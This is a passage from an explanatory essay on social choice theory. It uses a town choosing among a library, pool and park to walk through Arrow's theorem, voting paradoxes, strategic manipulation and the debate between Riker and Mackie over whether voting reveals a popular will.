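# Turning individual preferences into a community ranking when there is no right answer to find

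## The problem: many rankings, one community, nothing to check the answer against

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single preference or decision. It began in eighteenth-century France with the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured different ways of counting votes among three or more options. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Economists now use it to compare policies, political scientists use it to compare electoral systems, and computer scientists use it too.

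The hardest case is one in which a community has to rank several possible outcomes, its members rank them differently, and no fact outside their preferences settles which ranking is right. A town with one empty site and money for one project is in this position if its residents differ only in what they want. Somebody still has to produce a ranking, or at least pick a winner. Writers disagree about what could justify the result. Some think nothing can. Others point to the fairness of the rule, the quality of the discussion beforehand, the absence of remaining objections, or the members' combined welfare. A few think this case is rare because most such questions do have a right answer.

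### States, rankings and rules

The things to rank are states. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow defines a state very broadly, as a full description of who owns what, how much each person works and what the community does jointly, down to "the erection of statues to famous men." For most purposes, a state is just one possible outcome.

Each member ranks the states from best to worst. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two states the member either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. Arrow put no limit on the reasons behind a ranking. One member may rank states only by their own consumption, and another by how equally the town shares its income. Arrow observed that there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own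 land and his distaste for the existence of heathens in Central Africa. Counting the first and ignoring the second, as most people would, is already a value judgment.

A ranking records the order of a member's preferences but not their strength. A member who puts A above B might give up a month's wages to get A, or might barely notice the difference. Arrow left strength out on purpose because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people, and a good deal of later argument is about that omission.

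A profile is the list of all members' rankings, one for each member. With three states and no ties there are six possible rankings, so 100 members can produce 6¹⁰⁰ different profiles, about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. A social welfare function is a rule that turns every one of them into a single collective ranking. In symbols, if R₁ is the first member's ranking and so on up to Rₙ, the function F gives

F(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) = R,

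where R is the ranking for the community.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives two reasons to demand an answer for every profile, even though the community has only one. Arrow's reason is that people look for a procedure before they know what everyone's preferences will be. The economist Serge Kolm's reason, which holds even when the preferences are already known, is that preferences people might have had are relevant to justifying the rule. A resident who lost the vote can fairly ask what would have happened if more of her neighbours had agreed with her, and answering her requires a rule that covers more than the actual ballots.

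"Function" has its mathematical sense here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that only the mapping from profiles to results matters, so two different sets of counting instructions are the same rule if they always give the same result for the same profile.

A social choice function returns only one chosen state for each profile, rather than a ranking. Any collective ranking without a tie at the top also gives the community a choice, because it can take the state ranked first. But knowing only the winner does not tell the community what to choose if that winner becomes unavailable. Arrow wanted a ranking for this reason. He imagined a community that chooses repeatedly, sometimes with an option missing, and consults the same ranking each time.

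Terminology varies between writers. Arrow adapted the term "social welfare function" from Abram Bergson, whose function in effect assigned a number to each state. Some later writers call Arrow's functions "constitutions," and others use "social choice function" for rules that return a whole ranking. In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Thomas Mulligan sensibly tells readers to check each author's definitions.

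### Talking first, then counting

Arrow's model takes the members' rankings as given, but in a real community people talk before they vote, and some change their minds. Christian List's *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017) distinguishes a purely aggregative model, in which a rule combines whatever preferences people have, from a purely deliberative one, in which discussion leads directly to a decision. A mixed model uses both: "first talk, then vote."

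The mixed model has two steps. First, discussion, represented by a function D, turns the profile members start with into the profile they hold afterward. A social welfare function F then turns that second profile into a collective ranking. The whole process is F(D(R₁, …, Rₙ)).

D can be almost anything. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, gives examples in which every member adopts the view of one admired speaker, everyone goes along with the majority on each question, or nobody changes their mind. Advocates of deliberation don't have any of these in mind, but defining D this broadly is useful because it lets us ask precisely what any discussion could achieve if it had to satisfy certain conditions.

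For rankings, List requires that D accept every possible profile, return proper rankings, and keep a unanimous group unanimous. A member's starting ranking must also affect that member's final ranking in at least one case. Finally, for any two states A and B, views on A against B after discussion must depend only on views on A against B before it. With more than two states, the only D that meets all these conditions is the one under which nobody ever changes their mind.

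The proof splits D into one piece for each member. Each piece takes in everybody's initial rankings and returns a single ranking, so it is a social welfare function. A relative of Arrow's theorem shows that, under these conditions, each piece must always return the initial ranking of one fixed person. If that person were someone other than the member, the member's own initial ranking would never matter, which the conditions forbid. So each member ends up with the ranking they started with.

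List concludes that the pair-by-pair condition is the one to drop. This seems right, because people seriously debating a library against a swimming pool will soon bring up the park. But without the condition, views about the park can affect how the community ranks the other two, so a member may gain by misreporting what she thinks of the park.

Full consensus means that D leads to a profile of identical rankings. The second step is then unnecessary, since any sensible rule returns the shared ranking. But a simple count of first choices identifies only the top of that ranking. If everybody ranks the states ABC, the count puts A first and leaves B and C tied at zero. The philosopher Jon Elster described full consensus as the core of the deliberative ideal, in which rational discussion would tend towards unanimity and nobody would need a method of aggregation. List considers this unrealistic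 for most groups and mentions the Quakers as an often-cited exception.

The two steps also produce different kinds of agreement. Successful discussion changes people's opinions. Richard Bradley (2007) notes in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation* that aggregation leaves them unchanged. A resident who loses the vote accepts the result because she accepts the method, even if she still prefers another option.

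Bradley also finds a problem in moving from the first step to the second. People must state their rankings before these can be aggregated, and doing so gives others information that may change their own rankings. He imagines Alice telling Bob how she ranks some restaurants. Bob may then change his ranking because he wants to take her somewhere she likes, because he infers from her list which places are cheap, or because he trusts her taste. Announcing the revised rankings may lead to further revisions. Bradley expects the revisions to stop in practice, but sees no guarantee in principle. Under the two-step model, somebody must therefore decide when the discussion ends, and the result may depend on when they end it.

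Recent formal work mostly puts deliberation before voting. In the model of *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023), a majority and a minority start from different typical rankings, exchange information in small groups, update, and then vote. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) holds that in many public decisions voting is only the last step and should not replace deliberation. Its model adds people's tendency to stay close to whatever outcome is currently on the table. The protocol in *Deliberation via Matching* (2025) mixes the two steps. Voters who disagree about a pair of candidates meet in twos, and the results of their conversations count toward the final score with a weight w, alongside everyone's original votes. At w = 0 the protocol is ordinary voting. At higher values the conversations matter more, but the original profile always stays in the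 calculation, whereas in F(D(…)) it drops out.

### What it means to have no ground truth

A ground truth is a fact, independent of the members' preferences and the procedure, that makes one collective ranking correct. For a jury, the comparable fact is whether the defendant committed the crime, which was settled before the jury met. Each juror's vote is evidence about that fact. The jury can therefore be wrong, and a DNA test may show years later that it was. We can judge a voting rule for juries by how often its verdicts match the facts, which is the subject of Condorcet's jury theorem.

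The town's residents can build a library, a swimming pool or a park on the empty site. Suppose they all know what each would cost and who would use it, and they still want different things. Mulligan gives a similar example of a city with $10 million for culture, whose residents are split between renovating the libraries and founding a ballet company. If the town builds the pool, no later test could show that the park was the right answer. The town has only its residents' rankings to work from, and those rankings aren't evidence of a right answer.

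Silviu Pitis and Michael Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, call the jury's kind of task "collective estimation" and the town's kind "collective compromise." The difference affects which rules make sense. Mulligan describes three doctors choosing between two treatments, only one of which will save the patient. Two are residents, each with a 70% chance of picking the right one, and the third is a specialist with an 85% chance. If their errors are independent, the best rule weights each doctor by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that doctor's chance of being right. Each resident gets a weight of 0.85 and the specialist gets 1.73, so the specialist outvotes both residents combined. This rule is right 85% of the time, only slightly more often than a simple majority of the three, which is right 84.7% of the time. But a resident who complained about having no say would be putting fairness to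 doctors ahead of the patient.

This calculation can't be done for the town. There is no right building, so a resident can't have an 85% chance of wanting it. Without a meaning for p, the argument for giving the expert extra votes no longer applies. Pitis and Zhang therefore treat equal weight for each voter as the natural assumption when the task is compromise.

If the correct ranking of the states stayed the same however people's values changed, there would be, in Arrow's words, "an objective social good defined independently of individual desires," a view he associated with Plato's tradition. A social welfare function that expressed this good would return the same ranking for every profile of individual preferences, and Arrow's conditions exclude such functions. A defendant's guilt is fixed in this way, because different votes can change the estimate of it but not the fact itself. The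 town has no correct ranking that stays fixed when preferences change.

Real decisions usually involve both differing interests and mistakes about facts. Vincent Conitzer, in *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks*, calls the pictures that include only one of these extremes. Voters in an election have different interests, but they may also be unsure whether a candidate would work long hours, and some of them are mistaken about that. Likewise, a resident may rank the pool first because she wrongly believes that ticket sales will cover its costs, and discussion can correct her. There is no ground truth for the disagreement that remains after such errors are corrected.

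Mulligan doubts that many political disputes lack a right answer. He imagines an alderman who tells the city to stop arguing about taste and ask which project would make people happier. That question has an answer, so a city that accepts it has a ground truth. Mulligan thinks that in most political disputes, perhaps all, the parties believe at least implicitly that some objective standard applies. But residents can reject the alderman's standard without making a factual error. One may hold that the city owes a library to children who have nowhere quiet to study, even if another project would make people happier. The city then has to rank standards instead of projects. Disputes with no right answer are probably rarer than they first appear, but Mulligan's argument doesn't show that there are none.

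Where the problem does arise, a rule cannot be judged by how often it has been right. People can still examine how it behaves from one profile to another. They can ask whether the result would change if two members swapped ballots, whether the rule could ever override a preference that everybody shares, and whether it always returns a ranking. Arrow said that such conditions are value judgments and that anyone may question them, so members of a community can disagree about which conditions a rule should meet as well as about how to rank the states.

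### Majorities that go round in a circle

The most familiar rule fails the last of those tests. Pairwise majority voting puts one state above another whenever more members prefer it. Between two states this works well. Condorcet found what can happen with three. Suppose a third of the community ranks the states ABC, another third BCA and the rest CAB:

| Share of members | First | Second | Third |
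|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

The first and last groups prefer A to B, the first two prefer B to C, and the last two prefer C to A. Each of these majorities contains two thirds of the community, and together they form a majority cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The totals are inconsistent even though every member's ranking is consistent, because each majority is made up of a different set of people.

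No state here beats every other state in pairwise votes, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the community votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining state, as committees often do with amendments, the order of the votes decides the outcome, because the state that enters last wins. For example, if the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C, but if the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

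Counting the rankings differently will not produce a winner in this profile. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, each still held by a third of the community. A rule that returns a ranking and treats all members alike and all states alike must therefore declare a three-way tie. Unlike a cycle, a tie is a ranking, but it doesn't help the town choose a building. Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty far beyond majority voting, and sceptics about collective preference rely on it heavily.

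### One profile, three winners

Trouble does not require a cycle. Let the town have 100 residents, and let A be the library, B the swimming pool and C the park. The residents rank them as follows:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 24 | A | C | B |
| 31 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 20 | C | B | A |

The simplest rule counts first choices, as many elections do. The library gets 44, the pool 31 and the park 25, so A wins.

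Pairwise majority voting gives a different answer. The pool (B) beats both the library (A) and the park (C) 51 to 49, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The park beats the library 56 to 44. There is no cycle, so the collective ranking is BCA.

The Borda count, the rule Borda defended, uses every place on the ballot. A state gets one point for each state ranked below it on each ballot, so with three states a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none. (Some versions give three, two and one, which adds the same amount to every total and doesn't change the order.) The library has 44 first places and 5 second places, for 93 points. The pool has 31 and 40, for 102. The park (C) has 25 and 55, for 105, so it wins.

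| Rule | A | B | C | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 44 | 31 | 25 | ABC |
| Pairwise votes won | 0 | 2 | 1 | BCA |
| Borda points | 93 | 102 | 105 | CBA |

List's review relays two useful terms for these two problems. Collective choice is "unstable" when there is a majority cycle, because whatever is chosen, some majority would prefer something else. It is "ambiguous" when the result depends on the procedure, as it does here.

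Each winner has a strength and a weakness. More residents rank the library first than any other option, but a majority, 51, rank it last. The pool beats both rivals head to head, but it beats the park only narrowly. If two of the 31 residents who rank the pool first, the park second and the library last swapped their top two, the park would become the Condorcet winner. The park has the fewest last places, 20 against 29 for the pool, but also the fewest first places.

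The dispute between the pool and the park is the more interesting one, because the two rules behind it use the same numbers. An option's Borda total, found by scoring its places on the ballots, equals the number of votes it gets across all its pairwise contests. The pool gets 51 + 51 = 102, the park 49 + 56 = 105, and the library 49 + 44 = 93. Pairwise majority voting depends only on who won each contest, so it puts the pool first. The Borda count also depends on the size of the vote, and it puts the park first because the park's 56 votes against the library more than make up for its narrow loss to the pool.

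A supporter of the pool can object that the library shouldn't affect how the pool compares with the park. If the library dropped out, the same residents' opinions would put the pool ahead of the park 51 to 49, and the Borda count would also put the pool first. A supporter of the park can reply that a two-vote lead is a weak reason to disregard the rest of the rankings. Both supporters have all the rankings and have counted them correctly. Anyone who sees the ballots before choosing among these three rules can make whichever building they prefer win.

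## The sceptical view: no rule reveals what the community wants

The library, the pool and the park each won under a rule that a reasonable person could defend. This does not surprise a sceptic, who holds that only individual residents have preferences, so counting ballots cannot reveal what "the town" wants. The American political scientist William Riker made the best-known case for this view in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), drawing on theorems by Arrow, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, and Richard McKelvey. The theorems are proven, and the debate since then has been about what they imply for the idea of a popular will.

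### Arrow's five conditions

Condorcet, Borda and their successors took particular rules and studied their properties. Arrow started from the properties and asked which rules have them. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, there are five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible profile, including profiles in which members are indifferent between some states.
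- *Collective ordering.* The result is always a complete and transitive ranking. It may contain ties but never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every member strictly prefers one state to another, the collective ranking puts it above the other.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If every member ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x against y is also the same in both.
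- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no member whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more states, no social welfare function for a finite community meets all five.

None of the conditions looks demanding. Weak Pareto applies only when everyone agrees. Non-dictatorship is much weaker than equality, since it would allow a rule that gave one of the 100 residents fifty votes and everyone else one. Familiar rules also come close to meeting all the conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only collective ordering, and the Borda count fails only independence.

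"Dictator" is a technical term here, and a dictator need not have any power. One example in the encyclopedia is Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. The unrestricted domain condition excludes this harmless case, because the rule must also handle profiles in which Zelig disagrees with both of the others, and a dictator must prevail even then.

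### Why the conditions clash

A group of members is decisive over A against B if the community ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group does, however the other members rank them. By weak Pareto, the whole community is decisive over every pair. The proof shrinks this group until one person is left. The first step below adapts a lemma in Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), and the second uses a profile from Starr and Moon (2010).

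**Step one: a group that wins on one pair wins on all of them.** Suppose a group G prevails on A against B with everyone else opposed. Its members all prefer A to B, all other members prefer B to A, and the collective ranking puts A above B. Now take any profile in which the members of G rank the states ABC, while everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C as they please. Three things follow:

1. The collective ranking puts A above B, by independence, because everybody ranks those two as before.
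2. It puts B above C, by weak Pareto, because everybody prefers B to C.
3. It therefore puts A above C, because it is transitive.

This result holds however the members outside G rank A against C. By independence, it doesn't depend on where anyone ranks B either. So G is decisive over A against C.

In a second profile, the members of G rank the states CAB and everyone else puts A last. The collective ranking puts C above A by weak Pareto and A above B as before, so it puts C above B, again regardless of how the outsiders rank that pair. The first profile replaced the losing state in a pair, and this one replaces the winning state. Repeating these two steps shows that G is decisive over every pair, however many states there are.

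**Step two: a decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one.** Split a decisive group G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and choose this profile, which unrestricted domain allows:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

These are the three rankings of Condorcet's cycle, but the groups can now be any size. Everyone in G prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. There are two possibilities for where it puts A.

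If the community ranking puts A above C, then G₁ has prevailed alone, because everybody else prefers C to A. By step one, G₁ is decisive over every pair. If A is not above C, then C is at least level with A. Since B is above C, B is also above A. Only G₂ prefers B to A, so by the same step G₂ is decisive.

Either way, some smaller group is decisive. If we start with all 100 residents and repeat this step, after at most 99 rounds a single resident is decisive over every pair. That resident is a dictator, which the fifth condition forbids.

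The proof does not depend on majorities or points, so a cleverer way of counting cannot avoid the result. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the result as a claim about cycles: a rule that meets the other four conditions must violate transitivity for some profile. Condorcet's problem with majority voting therefore affects every non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimity and compares the states one pair at a time.

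Grossi explains intuitively why power ends up with one person. It seems natural that a community should prefer A to B when a large enough group does. Arrow's conditions force an odd notion of "large enough", in which the members shared by any two large groups also form a large group. In a finite community, the only groups that then count as large are those that contain one particular person.

### Which condition to give up

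One response is that a community need not be consistent. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to a collective. Arrow replied in 1963 that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path the community takes to reach it. Charles Plott later showed that this independence requires strict collective preference to be transitive, but not indifference. The community could therefore be indifferent between A and B and between B and C while still preferring A to C.

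The weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, but it doesn't help much. Gibbard proved that every rule satisfying all of them creates an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member can block any strict community preference opposed to her own. If the oligarchy is small, the rule is barely better than dictatorship. If it includes all 100 residents, everyone has a veto. The residents don't unanimously prefer any of the three buildings to another, so the town would be indifferent among all three.

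Another response is to restrict the domain, since some orderly profiles, such as single-peaked ones with an odd number of members, produce no cycles. But most of the debate has been about independence.

Arrow's own illustration of that condition confused matters. He imagined a candidate who dies after the polling and said that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on anyone's preferences about the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody's preferences change in this story, whereas the condition compares profiles in which preferences differ. In the town's vote, the Borda count put the park (C) ahead of the pool (B), 105 points to 102, with the library (A) third. Suppose four of the 31 residents who rank the buildings BCA come to prefer the library to the park and switch to BAC. Nobody has changed how they rank the pool against the park, yet the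 park falls to 101 points and the pool wins with 102.

That violates independence in Arrow's exact sense, but it is less clear whether it is a defect. A defender of the Borda count can point out that the four residents used to rank the park second and now rank it last, which is surely new information about their view of the park.

### The same four ballots, cast dishonestly

Suppose instead that the four residents have not changed their minds. They still rank the buildings BCA, but they expect a close race and write BAC to hurt the park's chances. The ballots are the same as before, so the pool wins again, and the four get their first choice instead of their second.

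Borda reportedly answered this kind of objection by saying that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who proposed similar methods in the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries respectively, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and strip themselves of all sins.

Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that the problem extends beyond Borda's rule. A social choice function is manipulable if, in at least one profile, a single member can get a winner she truly prefers by submitting a false ranking while all other ballots stay the same. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a social choice function is either manipulable or dictatorial if it accepts all profiles, always chooses exactly one state, and has at least three states that each win in some profile.

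The four residents acted together, whereas the theorem concerns one person acting alone. With a small change to the example, one resident is enough. If three of the four sincerely ranked the buildings BAC, the pool and the park would tie on 102, and if the town broke ties in favour of the park, the fourth resident could make the pool win by herself.

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves the theorem in the same way as the proof of Arrow's theorem above, by showing that a decisive group of two or more always contains a smaller decisive group, down to one person. Instead of independence, it assumes that nobody can manipulate the vote. The proof changes the ballots one member at a time, and if the winner switched where it shouldn't, the member whose ballot had just changed could have gained by lying. This link between the theorems provides a second argument for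 independence. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that voting rules ought to satisfy it because without it "you have gross manipulability."

Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, mentions one exception, drawing a single ballot at random and letting its first choice win. Nobody can gain by lying, since a ballot matters only if it is the one drawn. The theorem doesn't apply, because the same ballots can produce different winners. But the town would have a 44% chance of getting the library, which 51 residents rank last.

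Manipulation can also provoke more manipulation. Suppose some of the 20 residents who rank the buildings CBA find out about the plan to bury the park. If two of them report CAB, the park wins after all, with 101 points to the pool's 100 and the library's 99. If five do, the library wins with 102, even though a majority truly ranks it last, because voters on each side have put it above their real rival.

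The simpler rule of counting first choices has the same weakness. Grossi uses a case from the Roman Senate, with 102 senators for acquittal, 101 for banishment and 100 for death. Pliny insisted on a single vote among all three options, which acquittal would have won if every senator had voted for his first choice. But the senators who wanted death voted for banishment, and it won.

### Choosing the order of the votes

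Someone who controls the procedure can sometimes get the result they want without lying. In Condorcet's cycle the state that enters last wins, so a chair who wants A holds the vote between B and C first.

Members who look ahead can upset this plan. Those who rank the states BCA can see that if B wins the first vote, A will win the second, and they like A least. So they vote for C, which wins the first vote and then beats A. The chair can allow for this, because each of the three possible orders still produces a different winner when everyone looks ahead. She only needs to know whether the members will do so.

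Neither trick works on the town's original profile if the residents vote sincerely and every building is put to a vote, because the pool beats both of the others and so wins in any order. Control over the order matters when there is no Condorcet winner, and McKelvey showed how much it can matter.

McKelvey's theorem, in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976), is about options that vary along two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on roads and how much on schools. It assumes at least three voters, each of whom has an ideal point and prefers options nearer to it. They vote sincerely on one pair of options at a time, and a simple majority decides. If no option is a Condorcet winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other.

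An example with three councillors shows how. They must set annual budgets for roads and schools, written in that order in thousands of dollars. Ana's ideal is (100, 100), Ben's is (160, 100) and Cleo's is (100, 160). The table gives the distance from each councillor's ideal to four successive proposals.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who prefers it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (120, 120) | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | – |
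| (120, 81) | 27.6 | 44.3 | 81.5 | Ana and Ben |
| (178, 140) | 87.7 | 43.9 | 80.5 | Ben and Cleo |
| (23, 140) | 86.8 | 142.7 | 79.6 | Ana and Cleo |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, yet all three councillors prefer the first proposal to the last, which leaves almost nothing for the roads. Each vote makes two of them slightly better off and the third much worse off, and the loser changes from vote to vote. More votes could move the council even further from the first proposal.

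With two or more dimensions, there is usually no Condorcet winner. A point is unbeaten only if the voters' ideal points balance around it almost perfectly, and a small change in one voter's ideal usually destroys the balance. With one dimension and an odd number of voters, by contrast, the middle voter's ideal beats every other point.

The theorem shows that a path exists, but it doesn't show that a council will follow it. To lead a council along it, the person in charge must know everyone's preferences, control which proposals come up, and be able to stop the voting at the right moment. If Ana could propose (120, 120) again at the end, for example, it would pass unanimously. Political scientists in Riker's own circle, the Rochester School, took up this point. Kenneth Shepsle, one of Riker's students, argued in 1979 that legislative institutions keep majority voting stable when it would otherwise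 be unstable. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, whom Dowding cites, describe the instability theorems as facts about aggregation rules, not about how people behave.

### Riker's argument

Riker used "populism" for the view that voting reveals the will of the people, which should then become law. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes him as saying that populism depends on "the existence of a popular will discovered by voting." If voting discovers no such will, the law has nothing to follow. He concludes that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty."

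His first premise is that reasonable rules give different results for the same preferences. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule is satisfactory in every respect, so nobody can show that one result is the true one and the others are distortions. Riker called such results arbitrary in the sense that the residents' preferences give the town no reason to accept one of the three answers over the others. He did not mean that the results are random, since anyone with the ballots can work out who will win under each rule.

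A populist might retreat to a weaker claim. Dowding distinguishes strong populism, which holds that one result is *the* representation of the people's preferences, from weak populism, which holds that the result of any reasonable rule the community has adopted is *a* representation of them. The weak populist can say that the town wants the park according to the Borda count, which the town has agreed to use.

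Riker's other premises are meant to support this weaker claim. People can manipulate outcomes by voting strategically or controlling the agenda, and an observer who has only the ballots cannot tell when they have done so. For example, four residents who have come to prefer the library would hand in the same ballots as four who are pretending to prefer it. Riker concluded that manipulated outcomes are meaningless because they are manipulated, and that unmanipulated ones are meaningless "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a critical blog post).

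He still saw a use for voting. On the view he called liberalism, elections let citizens remove officials who have served them badly, and the threat of removal restrains those in power. Voters can remove officials without having a common will.

### Attacks on the inference

The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). They accept the theorems but attack Riker's assumption that a popular will could only be something a voting rule produces. A populist can instead treat the popular will as independent of any vote, and votes as evidence about it. The main question is then how reliable that evidence is. Two thermometers that sometimes give different readings don't show that there is no temperature, and a voting method that can go wrong may still be right most of the time.

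This is a good reply for populists who believe in a common interest that voters can judge correctly or incorrectly. Dowding observes that Riker starts with a definition of this kind and then switches to preferences without really attacking it. But the reply doesn't help the town, because its residents want different buildings and there is no right answer to find.

Coleman and Ferejohn's other reply, which doesn't need an independent standard, is that Riker's liberalism also relies on votes. If election results carry no information about what voters think, officials have no reason to expect that good conduct will keep them in office, so the threat of removal doesn't restrain them.

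Dowding defends Riker against this charge, which Mackie also makes. Dowding says that "arbitrary" doesn't mean random, so elections can restrain officials as long as bad ones are somewhat more likely to lose. That seems right, but if election results vary with what voters think of their officials, they carry some information about voters' opinions. Riker then can't also say that all outcomes are meaningless, only that they carry too little information to establish a popular will.

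### Mackie's attack on the premises

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie disputes the premises themselves. He rejects the first, arguing that Arrow's theorem is no threat because nobody has given a good reason to accept independence. He thinks the word "irrelevant" has misled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the 2000 American presidential election. It seems fair to ignore voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln when ranking Al Gore against George W. Bush, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

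Mackie's main example is a reception at which the caterer will serve only one drink. Dowding retells it with five guests from a business school and four from a law school. The business guests rank beer first and coffee second, and the lawyers rank coffee first and beer second. Beer wins by majority vote, 5 to 4, and also by the Borda count, 41 points to 40 on a list of six drinks. Then the lawyers are replaced by four teetotal theologians, who also rank coffee first but put beer last. Beer still beats coffee 5 to 4 in a majority vote, but the Borda count now gives coffee 40 points and beer 25. Mackie thinks the organiser should notice this change, and that a rule which satisfies independence prevents him from doing so.

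Dowding responds by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business guests rank these just below beer, and the theologians rank them below beer at the very bottom. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 points to 56, which again leaves the theologians with nothing to drink, although they are as opposed to beer as before. The result changed because the gap between two drinks on a ballot depends on how many others lie between them, which is a poor guide to how much anyone cares. An organiser who wanted alcohol could add the extra drinks to get this result. The theologians could respond by moving beer to the bottom of their ballots, which would cut its score to 45 and let coffee win.

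The example gives Mackie a reason to doubt independence, but no reason to think that the Borda count finds the popular will. Dowding thinks our sympathy for the theologians has little to do with a general will. We think a refusal to drink alcohol deserves special weight, and a community can give it that weight through rights that no vote overrides. Others would rather measure strength of preference directly, which requires comparisons between people that Arrow refused to make.

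Mackie's attack on the second premise is historical, and Dowding considers it the best part of the book. Riker and his followers claimed that manipulation is everywhere, but they found only about a dozen examples in nearly three thousand years of political history. Mackie goes through them, including the Wilmot Proviso (a proposal to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico) and Lincoln's election in 1860. In each case he argues that the manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it is very weak. He allows that politicians may try to control the agenda, but thinks their opponents are usually too experienced to be fooled.

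Mackie leaves out at least one awkward case. In 1978 Charles Plott and Michael Levine described how they had steered a flying club's decision about which planes to buy by designing the agenda. Mackie set the example aside as distasteful, which Dowding rightly says is not a good enough reason. The case also suggests that such control can work when the people designing the agenda know more than the voters, as Plott and Levine did. Riker's argument requires this situation to be more common than it is.

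Mackie argues that the third premise is inconsistent with Riker's claims about manipulation. To manipulate an agenda, a chair must know roughly what the voters want, and if she can find out, so can other people. Riker himself had to reconstruct the true preferences of dead politicians to claim that someone had manipulated them. Surveys, speeches and private letters are evidence about preferences, as ballots are. Mackie also objects to inferring "we can never tell" from "sometimes we can't tell." Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way, and compares him to a husband who fails to catch one of his wife's remarks and decides that he can never know what she has said.

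Strategic voting is harder to dismiss than agenda control. Dowding guesses that at most 5 to 10% of voters vote tactically in the ordinary sense, but he adds that nearly everybody does in a broader sense, because hardly anyone's favourite person in the country is on the ballot and people choose among those who have a chance. Riker's popular will would require complete rankings of all possible states of affairs, which no election collects. This defence makes Riker's conclusion safer but less alarming, since few residents would have supposed that the town's ballot revealed how they would rank every conceivable use of the site.

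*Empirical social choice*, Kurrild-Klitgaard's introduction to a journal issue marking thirty years of Riker's book, treats cycles, disagreement between rules and manipulation as phenomena to look for in real decisions. This is the right approach because the theorems establish that every rule of the relevant kind goes wrong for some profile of preferences, but not how often a community will meet such a profile. Arrow later remarked that he had only proved that all systems can work badly at times.

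Even in the profile where the three rules disagree, some statements about the residents' preferences are true whichever rule the town uses. A majority prefers the pool to the library, and a majority prefers the park to the library. If the ballots are honest, Riker's argument gives no reason to call these statements meaningless. It does count against the claim that the residents' rankings alone make the park, or the pool, the will of the town.

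The same doubts apply to markets, which some admirers say reveal what people want while voting does not. Dowding replies that someone who buys a beer instead of champagne shows only what she prefers at those prices and with her income. Buyers and sellers also bluff about what they would accept. If a fair bargain can be legitimate without revealing anyone's true preferences, perhaps a vote can be too, and its legitimacy would have to come from something other than discovering a popular will.

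## The procedural view: a fair rule is all the justification there can be

A proceduralist can accept nearly everything the sceptic says about the popular will. The ballots don't show what "the town" wants, and three reasonable rules lead to three different buildings. But the town still has to build something, and a resident who dislikes the result can ask whether her neighbours treated her fairly. If no building is the right one, a proceduralist thinks that is all she can ask. The result is legitimate because a fair rule produced it, just as whoever holds the ticket drawn in an honest raffle is the rightful winner.

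In Mulligan's example, friends with different tastes are choosing a restaurant. None of them is right or wrong, so a morally correct process is one that treats them all fairly. The philosopher Fabienne Peter defends a similar view of democracy in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008). She holds that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, and that its legitimacy doesn't depend on an independent standard of good outcomes.

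People already defend some voting practices this way. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) gives the example of the secret ballot, which measures some things less well than open voting because nobody can check how an individual voted. Defenders of the secret ballot value it for a property they consider more important than accuracy.

### Two states: the case for majority rule

With two states, it is possible to say exactly what a fair rule is. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

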